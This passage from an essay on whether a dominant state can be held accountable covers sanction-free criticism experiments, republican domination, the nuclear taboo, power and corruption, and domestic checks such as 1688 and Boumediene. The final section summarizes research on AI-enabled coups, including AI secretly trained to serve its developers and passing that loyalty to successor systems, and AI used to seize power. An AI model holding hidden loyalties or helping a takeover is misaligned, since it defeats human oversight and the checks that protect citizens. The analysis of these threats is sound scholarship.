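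Keohane uses "sanction" broadly, which brings his view even closer to Philp's. He describes justices of the United States Supreme Court as deliberately shielded from most forms of accountability, since they serve for life and Congress cannot cut their salaries. They must still justify their decisions in writing, and he says that a devastating critique of an opinion can count as a sanction. If so, many cases that Philp might offer as answerability without sanctions would involve mild sanctions on Keohane's view. Keohane's truism then becomes easier to satisfy, because people with no armies or money may still be able to embarrass a government.

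One argument for keeping the stricter meaning is practical. Lindberg (2013) warns that accountability is only one of many ways to constrain the misuse of power, and that the term should not be applied to all of them. If diplomats call a reporting procedure "accountability", the people it is supposed to protect may expect more than it can deliver. It would be clearer to say that the state has agreed to answer questions, and then to ask how much that is likely to achieve.

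### Experiments with criticism and no penalty

Economists have used the dictator game, a very simple form of unchecked power, to test whether criticism alone changes behaviour. The experimenters give one person, the divider, a sum of money, and the divider decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Anticipated verbal feedback induces altruistic behavior* (2008), ran the game with 276 students at the Stockholm School of Economics. Each divider received six notes worth 120 Swedish kronor in total, about $16. The dividers went behind a screen one at a time, decided how many notes to leave in an envelope, and sealed it. An assistant took the envelopes to the recipients in another room.

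In 53 of the pairs the game ended there. In the other 85, the recipient could write anything on a form that went back to the divider, and the divider knew this before choosing. Nobody learned who their partner was, and no money changed hands afterwards.

The prospect of a message made dividers more generous. They gave away an average of 24.84 percent of the money without messages and 34.12 percent with them, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.023). The share who gave nothing fell from 42 to 21 percent, and the share who split the money equally rose from 30 to 48 percent. All 18 recipients who got nothing wrote back, and 17 of them expressed disapproval, some in foul language.

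Ellingsen and Johannesson then compared their result with an earlier experiment on very similar students, in which the recipient could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Proposers in that experiment offered about 35 percent, almost the same as dividers who faced only a message. The researchers caution that they had not randomly assigned students to the two experiments. Still, if the comparison is roughly right, the threat of an angry note worked about as well as the threat of rejection.

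Xiao and Houser (2009), in *Avoiding the sharp tongue*, also found that significantly fewer dividers kept the maximum when the other person could respond in writing. Ellingsen and Johannesson report that a 2007 version of that work found smaller effects than their own study did, and no similar rise in equal splits. They suggest that its messages were easier to dismiss. Xiao and Houser had asked participants to avoid foul or threatening language and had not required dividers to read the messages.

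Schmidt, Schwieren and Vollmann (2020), in *The Value of Verbal Feedback in Allocation Decisions*, asked whether people would pay to escape criticism. They gave 117 dividers a choice between splitting €10 equally and keeping €8. In one version of the experiment, dividers would receive a message from their partner unless they paid to block it, at a price of up to €1. Dividers who had kept €8 were on average willing to pay something, while those who had shared equally showed no clear willingness to do so. The selfish dividers mostly said they expected a negative message, and a third mentioned shame or guilt. (In another version, where dividers had to pay to receive a message, some selfish dividers were willing to pay for that too. Many were curious, or wanted to let the other person express their feelings.)

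These experiments are good evidence that people with unchecked power sometimes care what their victims say, but they are weak evidence about states. A student's willingness to give up $5 to avoid an insult doesn't show that a cabinet would give up an oilfield. The student also decides alone and reads the reply in person, whereas a head of government shares the decision with dozens of people and may see foreign criticism only in a summary prepared by staff. Nearly everyone in the experiments would recognise an equal split as fair, but governments that seize territory usually argue that it was theirs, and many of their citizens believe them.

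The rules of the game also came from outside. The experimenters promised the recipients a chance to reply and made sure that the replies arrived. Students who kept €8 had to pay if they wanted to avoid criticism, but a dominant state could avoid it without paying, by withdrawing from a tribunal or refusing visas to investigators. The laboratory results suggest that answerability can restrain someone who has to listen, but they do not explain how weaker countries could make a dominant state listen.

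### Living under a power that behaves well

Philosophers in the republican tradition, who take freedom to mean not living at another's mercy, object even to a dominant state that listens to others and treats them fairly for decades. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out the influential version of this view that Philip Pettit developed in the 1990s. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another only if it can interfere with impunity as well as at will. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order, so that the slave can live much as he likes, but only with the master's permission.

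The words "with impunity" connect this argument to Keohane's. If the master would suffer for mistreating the slave, he could no longer do it at will. Pettit calls the capacity the slave lacks "antipower", and Hamilton describes it as reciprocal power over the people or institutions that govern one's life. Interference does not have to be domination if the weaker party controls it, as when an alcoholic asks a friend to lock up the drinks. Likewise, a small country that asks a stronger one to patrol its airspace need not become less free if it can cancel the arrangement, though it might not dare to cancel if the stronger country is dominant.

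Domination can also change how people behave before anyone interferes with them. Slaves learn to guess what their master would dislike. During the Cold War, Finland was independent and had free elections, but its leaders and publishers took care not to offend the neighboring Soviet Union. Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Finnish publisher turned down *The Gulag Archipelago*, and a Swedish firm published the Finnish translation instead. Someone who counted only Soviet interventions in Finnish publishing would have missed this influence.

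The best objection comes from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea that freedom is the absence of interference. They argue that this idea can account for such cases if we consider which combinations of actions are open to people and how likely others are to prevent them. A country that can criticise its neighbour or be left in peace, but not both, has lost an option and is therefore less free. If the neighbour would not mind the criticism, the country has lost very little. On this view, a stronger party's ability to interfere matters only as far as it affects the probability of interference.

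If a dominant state has a 1 percent chance of attacking a small country in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is about 40 percent. If the same country instead lies between two rival powers and has a 2 percent chance each year of being dragged into their wars, the chance of that happening at least once in fifty years is about 64 percent. On Carter and Kramer's view, the country may well be freer under the dominant state. A republican could reply that the country would still be at the dominant state's mercy, but would have to explain why that should matter more to its people than a much higher risk of war.

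I think Carter and Kramer are right that a small country could reasonably choose the safer position. But the choice depends on a risk that nobody can estimate with much confidence fifty years ahead, and that the dominant state's next leaders could change. Their argument also does not show that the dominant state is accountable. If the risk stays low, the small country is lucky to have such a neighbour, but it still has no recognised way to penalise any abuse.

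Republicans disagree about what would remove the domination. Pettit wants the people subject to a power to share in controlling it. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), requires less. He considers power arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Suppose soldiers of a dominant state occupy a foreign town and always follow a published rule against searching homes without a warrant. On Lovett's account, the rule could make the townspeople less dominated, even though they did not write it and cannot punish anyone who breaks it. On Pettit's, they would still need some control over the soldiers or those who command them.

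## The reply from internalized norms

Two soldiers in an occupied town may both refuse to search homes without a warrant. One fears a court martial. The other thinks such searches are wrong, or has followed the rule for so long that breaking it does not occur to him. If the army stops punishing unlawful searches, only the second soldier is likely to keep following the rule.

Defenders of internalized norms think the officials and citizens of a dominant state may come to see certain acts, such as trading in slaves or dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, as things their country does not do. It then matters less that nobody abroad could punish such an act, because nobody in the government proposes it. Realists object that leaders change their minds, but a single leader cannot easily undo a belief that thousands of officials and most voters share.

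### How a rule becomes a habit

The organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen distinguish two ways of deciding what to do. An official who follows a logic of consequences considers what each option would lead to and picks the one that best serves her aims. One who follows a logic of appropriateness asks what sort of situation she is in and what someone in her position ought to do. The economists' condition for deterrence, which weighs an expected penalty against the gain from abuse, applies only to the first official. The second does not base her decision on the penalty, so she has no reason to behave differently when the chance of one falls to zero.

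In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They describe how a norm spreads between states in three stages. In the first, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and their doctors as neutrals. He and his colleagues had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war.

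The next stage is a cascade. Once about a third of states have accepted a norm, others tend to follow quickly, even if their citizens are not demanding it. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments join a cascade because they want to look legitimate and fit in, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Professional training and repetition help bring this about.

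In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), the legal scholar Harold Koh argues that governments, companies and campaigners repeatedly meet in courts and negotiations, where they have to settle what a rule means. That meaning then enters domestic statutes, judgments, military manuals and checklists, and eventually officials comply as a matter of routine. One of his examples is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it that would have allowed much more testing. Senators and former negotiators objected, Congress restricted money for the tests, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the older reading. But in 2002 the United States left the treaty, using its withdrawal clause. Its officials had learned to follow the treaty while it was in force, but this did not commit them to staying in it.

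Finnemore and Sikkink also give reasons to doubt that a dominant state will readily adopt new norms. They expect the keenest adopters to be governments that feel insecure about their standing, and a dominant state has the least cause to feel insecure. Campaigners can sometimes use aid or loans to push a weak state into accepting a norm, but they usually have to persuade a powerful one. The United States at first supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines but then refused to back the treaty, and the norm spread without it. It kept its mines in South Korea but continued to explain why it needed them, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that it recognised the norm.

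An internalized norm does not necessarily protect anyone, either. People once took slavery, imperialism and racial hierarchy for granted, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms never look bad to those who promote them. The Athenian envoys at Melos also appealed to a rule they thought everyone followed. Weaker countries therefore need a dominant state to have internalized the right norms before they depend on it.

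### The nuclear taboo

The case that both sides cite most is the non-use of nuclear weapons. The United States has used none since August 1945, even in the four years when no other country had any, and it has since fought several wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint. In her account, a moral prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima and came to shape which options American leaders thought they could consider.

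Nina Tannenwald's cases show the prohibition on using nuclear weapons changing over time. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They saw it as an obstacle created by other people's opinions. By contrast, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Gulf War of 1991, recalls in his memoirs telling the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, that they were not going to "let that genie loose". Cheney agreed, but asked him to look into the nuclear options anyway.

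Powell's staff found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to do serious damage to one Iraqi armoured division, and Powell writes that this settled any doubts he had about their practicality. The episode fits Tannenwald's account, because Powell and Cheney had ruled the weapons out before they saw the study. But it also fits the more mundane explanation that the weapons were not much use in the desert. And Cheney would not have asked for a study if using them had been strictly unthinkable.

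This ambiguity affects the whole historical record. Leaders who decline to use a nuclear weapon may be following a norm or worrying about fallout, allies or escalation. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that the most deeply internalized norms are hard to detect because nobody discusses whether to follow them. If the archives contain no such discussion, the norm may have been very strong, or the occasion may never have arisen.

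### What Americans say they would support

Survey experiments avoid this problem by creating the occasion. Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains that a taboo should not weaken easily when people's view of the costs and benefits changes. Researchers can therefore vary the costs and benefits and see whether attitudes change.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, had roughly 750 American adults read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria and the president had to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 percent, about half did. According to *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011), a post on the political science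 blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, most of those who still preferred the conventional strike worried that using a nuclear weapon first would set a dangerous precedent, rather than being morally opposed to nuclear weapons.

The worry about setting a precedent is about consequences, and a state can lose it by becoming stronger. A precedent is dangerous to the country that sets it only if others may be able to follow it, and the people of a dominant state might reasonably think that no one would dare to.

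Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino made the choice much harsher in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which modelled its scenario on President Truman's decision in 1945. The polling firm YouGov presented the scenario to several hundred Americans. In the scenario, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and the United States invades, but the war stalls. The president can march on Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, its second-largest city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians.

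About 56 percent preferred the nuclear strike. In a version where it would kill two million civilians, 48 percent still preferred it, and around 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. In a third version, conventional bombing would kill the same 100,000 people, and about 67 percent preferred that to the ground war. The difference between 67 and 56 percent suggests that some Americans do object to nuclear weapons as such. That difference is small for an act that is supposed to be unthinkable, and the figures give even less support to the norm against killing civilians.

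Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India about nuclear attacks, varying which country used the weapon. In his summary for Lawfare, support ranged from 37 to 54 percent and was no lower when an ally or partner launched the attack than when the respondent's own government did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. He recounts that American officials expected otherwise in 1950, when a National Security Council paper predicted that more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. If his findings are right, a dominant state would have little outrage to fear from friendly publics, and that fear would be a poor substitute for an internalized norm.

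Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments test norms with invented scenarios that have no real political stakes or context. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics. They found that most Americans do think it wrong to target civilians, and that prompting people to consider this could lower their support for the strike. The scenarios are also unrealistically clear, because participants learn the odds of success and the number of soldiers the bomb will save, which no president would know. But presidents do hear confident estimates from their advisers, and a norm that gives way whenever someone presents a favourable estimate offers little protection.

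A more basic objection is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money argues that elites and the public clearly differ, since almost nobody in Washington had seriously proposed using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, whereas some policymakers had thought preventive nuclear war a good option fifty years earlier. The political scientist Reid Pauly found better evidence in declassified records of more than two dozen wargames played by American officials and experts. His *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) reports that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none, but their reasons included practical worries as well as ethical ones.

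*Nuclear shibboleths*, a recent essay in the journal *International Organization*, calls the survey literature impressive but "theoretically problematic." Part of the difficulty is that people can avoid nuclear weapons for different reasons, which would lead them to react differently to new weapons. An official who objects to burning a city might accept a small, precise warhead aimed at a bunker in the desert, while one who opposes any use of nuclear weapons would refuse both. The two have behaved identically since 1945, so only their response to the new weapon would distinguish them.

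The surveys weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have internalized a nuclear taboo. They do less damage to Tannenwald's claim about leaders, and in one respect they support it, since if a majority of voters would have approved of a nuclear strike in some past war, fear of the voters cannot be what stopped the president. But a norm held mainly by a few hundred senior officials is more fragile than one shared by a whole society, because a new president can replace most of those officials within months.

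### Whether gaining power changes people

Even people who sincerely hold a norm may abandon it after they are promoted. They usually come to think certain conduct wrong before they have the power to engage in it, and power might change them.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested this on business students at a Swiss university. In their second experiment, they asked everyone which way of dividing money a responsible leader would choose. Only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers told the whole group this result. They then picked 168 students at random to be leaders, each with one follower. In each of several rounds, a leader could keep the standard division of 100 points for the leader and 70 for the follower, split the money evenly at 90 each, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. Some leaders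 later received more power: first two extra followers, then a fourth option that gave the leader 250 points and cut each of the three followers to 10.

Of the leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never took a selfish option in the later rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Students who had scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power. This effect was largest in people with high testosterone. In a simpler experiment with 162 leaders, the estimated chance of a selfish choice rose from 39 percent with one follower and three options to 78 percent with three followers and four options.

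Some of this may reflect temptation rather than corruption. The fourth option was worth three times as much to the leader as the ordinary selfish one, and most of the change in the second experiment came after the researchers introduced it. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra followers also made selfishness look less harmful, because the leader took 20 points from each of three people instead of 60 from one. This distinction may not matter to weaker countries, since dominance also brings larger temptations.

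*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 445 students at another European university. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, and leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. But in one earlier study that the paper reviews, power made people less willing to lie for someone else's benefit, though more willing to lie for their own. In another, power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. The Athenians would have predicted the opposite. The result may mean that some people feel responsible for those who depend on them completely.

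Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on whether they helped or shared. ("State" here means a temporary feeling, not a country.) Power made people clearly more generous when others could observe the behaviour. When the behaviour was hidden, the estimated effect was negative, though the range of uncertainty just included zero. Only 23 of the 106 results bear on this comparison, and some entries in the paper's table of studies give an effect and a margin of error with opposite signs, so the exact figures need caution. The pattern is still a problem for the reply, because an internalized norm is supposed to hold when nobody is watching, and these people behaved better when they were observed.

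These results do not transfer directly to governments. The Swiss students had agreed on their norm only a few minutes before breaking it, while an army lawyer has spent a career learning hers. The students also took the money for themselves. A minister who seizes a neighbour's fishing grounds can tell himself he is acting for his country's fishermen, and may feel no guilt to overcome. Even so, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that people who sincerely reject an abuse today will still reject it once they can easily commit it.

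Power may also change the standards of people who lack it. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse*, one member of each group could punish the others. Nearly everyone agreed that it was wrong for this person to contribute too little while forcing the rest to contribute more. But powerless members who happened to experience this treatment came to think it less wrong. If the same happens between countries, the victims of a dominant state may gradually stop protesting, and its officials will hear fewer reminders of the norm.

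### A president's own morality

In January 2026, days after American special forces went into Caracas and removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, New York Times reporters asked President Trump whether there were any limits on his global powers. He answered, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me." He added that he did not need international law and was not looking to hurt people.

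When the reporters pressed him on whether his administration had to abide by international law, he said, "I do," then added, "It depends what your definition of international law is." According to the Irish Times' *‘I don’t need international law’*, a reprint of the article from the reporters' newspaper, he made clear that he would decide when such limits applied to the United States. He acknowledged some constraints at home, though he thought judges could restrict his domestic policies only "under certain circumstances". He suggested that he might reissue his tariffs as licensing fees if the Supreme Court struck them down.

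The interview as a whole is more complicated than its most quoted line. Trump named a moral limit, accepted that international law applied to him, and defended the Venezuelan operation by saying that Maduro's government had been a real threat. People who completely reject a standard do not usually argue that they have met it. But Koh's process requires other people, such as judges and allied governments, to have a say in what a rule means. Trump's "I do" commits him to very little if he alone decides what counts as international law.

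In Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, a norm is a shared standard, and people recognise a breach because others disapprove of it. A leader's conscience is therefore not yet an internalized norm. If the State Department, the armed forces and both parties in Congress took a prohibition on seizing territory for granted, a president who wanted to seize some would meet objections from people who had never needed to discuss it before. A prohibition that exists only in the president's mind lasts until he changes it or leaves office. Trump seemed to think of foreign policy in similarly personal terms. When asked whether China's leader, Xi Jinping, might now move against Taiwan, he said Xi might do so under a different president but not under him.

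Trump also showed how a rule can lapse. L'Orient Today's *Trump says 'my own morality' is only restraint on global power* (2026) reports him saying that he prohibited his family's foreign business deals in his first term and got no credit for it. Then, he said, "I found out that nobody cared, and I'm allowed to." By his own account, he kept the rule to win approval and dropped it when none came. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, governments behave this way in a cascade, before a norm has become habitual. A dominant state that follows norms for this reason will continue only while others care whether it does and it values their approval.

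The interview is only the president's own account of his power, and leaders often exaggerate how free they are. The day after the interview, the Senate agreed to debate a measure limiting further military action in Venezuela, although according to L'Orient Today he would probably veto it.

### A norm without a judge

If the norm against using nuclear weapons first is as strong as Tannenwald believes, and holds for another century among American presidents, generals and officials, the United States will show restraint and countries without nuclear weapons will be safer than realists expect. But these countries will not be holding it to account. They will have a standard to appeal to, but no recognized judge and no way to penalize a breach. They may never notice the lack of accountability while the norm holds, but Pettit would still call them dominated, because Americans could revise the norm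 among themselves without asking anyone else.

Norms seldom last on belief alone, however. Colleagues disapprove of people who break them, and subordinates sometimes refuse to help. When an American general tells the president that an order is unlawful and refuses to carry it out, the general judges the president by a shared standard and penalizes him for ignoring it. Even if the general acts purely from conscience, he has the power to obstruct the president, and he answers to the American legal system, not to the foreigners whom the order would have harmed.

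## The reply from domestic institutions

A general who refuses an unlawful order is one of many people inside a state who can obstruct its government. Defenders of domestic institutions argue that judges, legislators, journalists, voters and officials can check a state that no foreign power can stop, even after its leaders have changed their minds about what is right.

This reply relies on countervailing power inside the state, so its proponents have to explain why a government that commands an army would obey judges who have no forces of their own.

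### Why a ruler with an army might obey a court

Lawyers often ask this about international law, which has no police force above states to enforce it. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, point out that constitutional law has the same problem, since no police force stands above the United States government and the Supreme Court has no money or troops to coerce a president with. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main designers, dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" that majorities in every state had repeatedly broken. He hoped instead to give officeholders selfish reasons to resist one another. Goldsmith and Levinson later discussed on a Lawfare podcast how much this scheme resembles the balance of power between countries.

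Governments sometimes appear to obey a constitution when it is not really constraining them. Goldsmith and Levinson observe that the Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority, and that many constitutional rules forbid things that nobody in power much wants to do. But popular presidents do leave office after two terms, and populous states put up with a Senate in which small states have as many votes as they do. There are several theories about why the powerful accept limits like these.

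The best-known historical case is England after the revolution of 1688. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, begin with the Crown's earlier habit of forcing its subjects to lend it money. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 it cut the rate to 8 percent, and it did not repay the lenders until 1628.

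In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament, which represented many of the people who lent the money. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. North and Weingast give two reasons the Crown kept to this settlement. The opposition had already dethroned two kings, so its threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also agreed to vote enough tax revenue to run the government, which let William fight a major war against France.

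Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and reached £78 million by 1750. The government paid 14 percent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government's promises.

Sussman and Yafeh dispute part of this in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title. They find that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders demand in case a borrower defaults, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Rates also swung with wars and political instability. The new institutions therefore do not seem to have reassured lenders straight away. Yet they lent the government far more than before, which is hard to explain if the settlement made no difference to them.

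More damagingly, North and Weingast themselves concede that the English Crown had no standing army and that its opponents would probably have lost if it had. A modern government has one, so the English case alone does not show that a parliament can bind a ruler who commands troops.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) offers a more general explanation, in which citizens protect their rights by coordinating against a ruler who violates them. Suppose a king wants to seize 3 from the northern half of his country. Each half loses 1 by resisting, and the king falls only if both resist. If the northerners resist alone, they lose 4 instead of 3, so they submit. If the southerners join them, the king falls and the north loses only 1. But the southerners would lose 1 defending other people's property, and the king can offer them a share of what he takes.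 They have a reason to help only if they expect the northerners to do the same for them later.

A constitution can make this easier by specifying in advance which acts both halves should resist together. James II's family had rewritten the charters of many towns to keep the rival Whig party out of Parliament, and in the mid-1680s the towns with new charters returned 104 members, only one of them a Whig. James then united his opponents by turning on his own supporters, who joined the Whigs and helped to remove him.

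The same reasoning applies to people who carry out a government's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) consider administrators whom a government asks to violate people's rights. A police commander who refuses to arrest the opposition's leaders may lose her job if her colleagues obey, but the government can't easily dismiss every commander if they all refuse. If everyone knows that the law forbids such arrests, and knows that everyone else knows it, each commander has more reason to expect the others to refuse. The law can then restrain the government even if no court has time to rule.

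Commanders also need to trust the ruler they serve. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income and has to fight off challengers who arrive at random. If he has n captains and his rival has m, his chance of winning is

nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much a larger force helps. The captains want pay after the battle, when the ruler no longer urgently needs them and nobody above him can make him keep his promise.

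Suppose the island yields 100 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Let s be 1.5. If the ruler and his rivals have fifteen captains each, a captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. A ruler who pays all fifteen can expect future income worth about 417 today. If the captains never talk to one another, he can quietly cheat three of them and raise that to about 420. Captains who work this out will not believe he means to keep fifteen. But if they meet regularly at court, and a complaint from any one would make the rest stop fighting for him, cheating is worth only 400, so he pays them all.

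The ruler is better off with a court that could ruin him, because it lets him recruit a larger force than he could with promises alone. Myerson's argument works for a ruler with an army, since the court consists of the people who lead the army. But the court protects only those people. Myerson says that the essential bargain is between a leader and his active supporters, and that the general population is not a party to it.

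### Whether the checks protect outsiders

Foreigners are even further outside the bargain. A king who robs an island across the sea has not harmed anyone whose resistance could bring him down, and he can share the proceeds with both the north and south of his own country. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists mutual benefit between rulers and the citizens who contract with them among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution, and foreigners are not party to that contract. Goldsmith and Levinson suggest that Democrats in office may leave Republicans free to criticise them because the Republicans will be in office later, but foreigners will never hold office. They also write that American courts are cautious on subjects that elected officials care about intensely, and they include foreign affairs among these.

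Good domestic institutions can make a state more dangerous abroad. North and Weingast argue that England could not have beaten France without its financial revolution, and that the changes of 1688 allowed it to pursue world dominance. The Parliament that protected English lenders thus helped pay for an empire whose subjects had no vote in Parliament's elections.

Those subjects once had a champion in Parliament, Edmund Burke. Warren Hastings governed Bengal for the East India Company, a trading company that had come to rule large parts of India. In 1787 the House of Commons impeached Hastings, and Burke led the prosecution before the House of Lords. The charges included demanding ever larger payments from the ruler of Benares and helping to seize the treasure of the Begums of Oudh, two women of a princely family allied with the Company. Burke said he accused Hastings in the name of the people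 of India, and denied that a British official's moral duties changed with geography.

Hastings's trial opened in February 1788. The Lords sat on fewer than 150 days over the next seven years, and in April 1795 they acquitted him on every charge. His defence had cost him about £70,000, and the Company gave him an annuity of £4,000. The people of Benares got nothing, and they had not been able to start the case themselves. The case owed a good deal to Philip Francis, a British rival who had fought a duel with Hastings and afterwards helped Burke prepare the charges.

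Seven years of public accusation was a real penalty, and it may have made later governors more careful. The historian Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that the accusations also helped make British rule respectable by treating the abuses as one man's misconduct. Parliament judged how one official had used British power in India while it continued to extend that power.

A court did more for Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born citizen of Bosnia. In October 2001, at American urging, Bosnian police arrested him and five other men on suspicion of plotting to attack the United States embassy in Sarajevo. A Bosnian court ordered their release in January 2002 for lack of evidence. Bosnian authorities still handed them to American forces, who flew them to the naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. The Bush administration had chosen the base partly because its lawyers thought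 American courts would not hear cases from there.

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that foreigners held at Guantanamo could challenge their detention in federal court. It struck down the provision Congress had passed to prevent such challenges. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the other branches had no power to "switch the Constitution on or off at will". That November, a judge appointed by President Bush examined the evidence and ordered the release of Boumediene and four of the other detainees in the case. Boumediene left for France in May 2009.

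This is the strongest case for the reply. An American court ordered Boumediene's release after a Bosnian court could not protect him, and a government at war obeyed. But the protection depended on where the government held him. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to extend the ruling to foreigners captured outside Afghanistan and held at Bagram, an American air base there. Boumediene had also spent more than seven years in prison before his release. A court order cannot undo an invasion or a bombing, and judges usually leave decisions about those to politicians.

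In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president. On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution requiring Congress's approval for further military action there. Five Republicans joined the Democrats, and President Trump said that none of the five should ever win office again. Two of them, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, changed sides after Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave them assurances, including that there were no American troops in Venezuela. On 14 January Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie to set the resolution aside. A similar measure failed in the House on 22 January on a tied vote of 215 to 215.

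The senators made the administration explain itself, so there was some answerability. They mostly asked about American concerns, such as whether soldiers would be in danger and whether Congress would have a say. Venezuelans might have gained from a limit on military action, but nobody in either chamber represented them. Even if the resolution had passed both houses, Trump could have vetoed it.

Foreigners fared better a month later, in a case about tariffs. Trump had used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. A toy company in Illinois, a wine importer in New York and other small American businesses sued, as did a group of US states. On 20 February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. Foreign exporters benefited as much as the Americans who bought from them,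 without having to sue.

Trump announced a new worldwide tariff the same day under another law, which limits such tariffs to 15 percent and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days. He could therefore keep some of the policy, but only within limits Congress had already set. Foreigners gained even this much because American importers were paying the tariffs and had good reason to challenge them in court. When the United States bombs a foreign village, there may be no American business with a financial reason to sue.

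Outsiders who depend on domestic institutions need someone inside the state to take up their case, such as an importer with the same interest, a politician with a grudge, or a lawyer who thinks the government is wrong. These people can matter a great deal, as Boumediene found. But they choose which cases to take, and the outsiders cannot dismiss them for choosing badly.

### A government that needs fewer people

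These checks work because a government needs people. The English Crown needed taxpayers and lenders, Weingast's king needs at least half the country not to resist him, and Myerson's ruler needs captains. If machines could do the captains' work, the ruler would not have to promise captains anything and would have no reason to keep a court that could ruin him.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who tries to seize power illegally has always needed other people's help, and many attempts have failed because soldiers would not fire on a crowd or officials would not carry out decrees. AI that could fight, administer and plan would reduce the number of people whose help was needed. A head of state might order that military AI systems be built to obey him personally. The developers of an AI system might secretly train it to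 serve them, and it might then pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped to design. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover before anyone else could respond.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise warn of a takeover by whoever controls AI far more capable than people. They also think AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade while courts and legislatures keep roughly their present pace. Boumediene waited more than six years for the Supreme Court to rule that he could challenge his detention. At ten times the usual pace, technology would advance by about sixty years during a case that long, and the government might no longer need the people whose obedience the court relied on.

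Domestic checks can weaken without anyone planning a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they gain wealth and power from people's work. Governments build schools and tolerate some opposition partly because an educated, willing population pays more tax. If AI produced most of the income, those in charge would have less reason to care whether ordinary people were healthy, skilled or content. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the idea that governments with plentiful oil can neglect their citizens.

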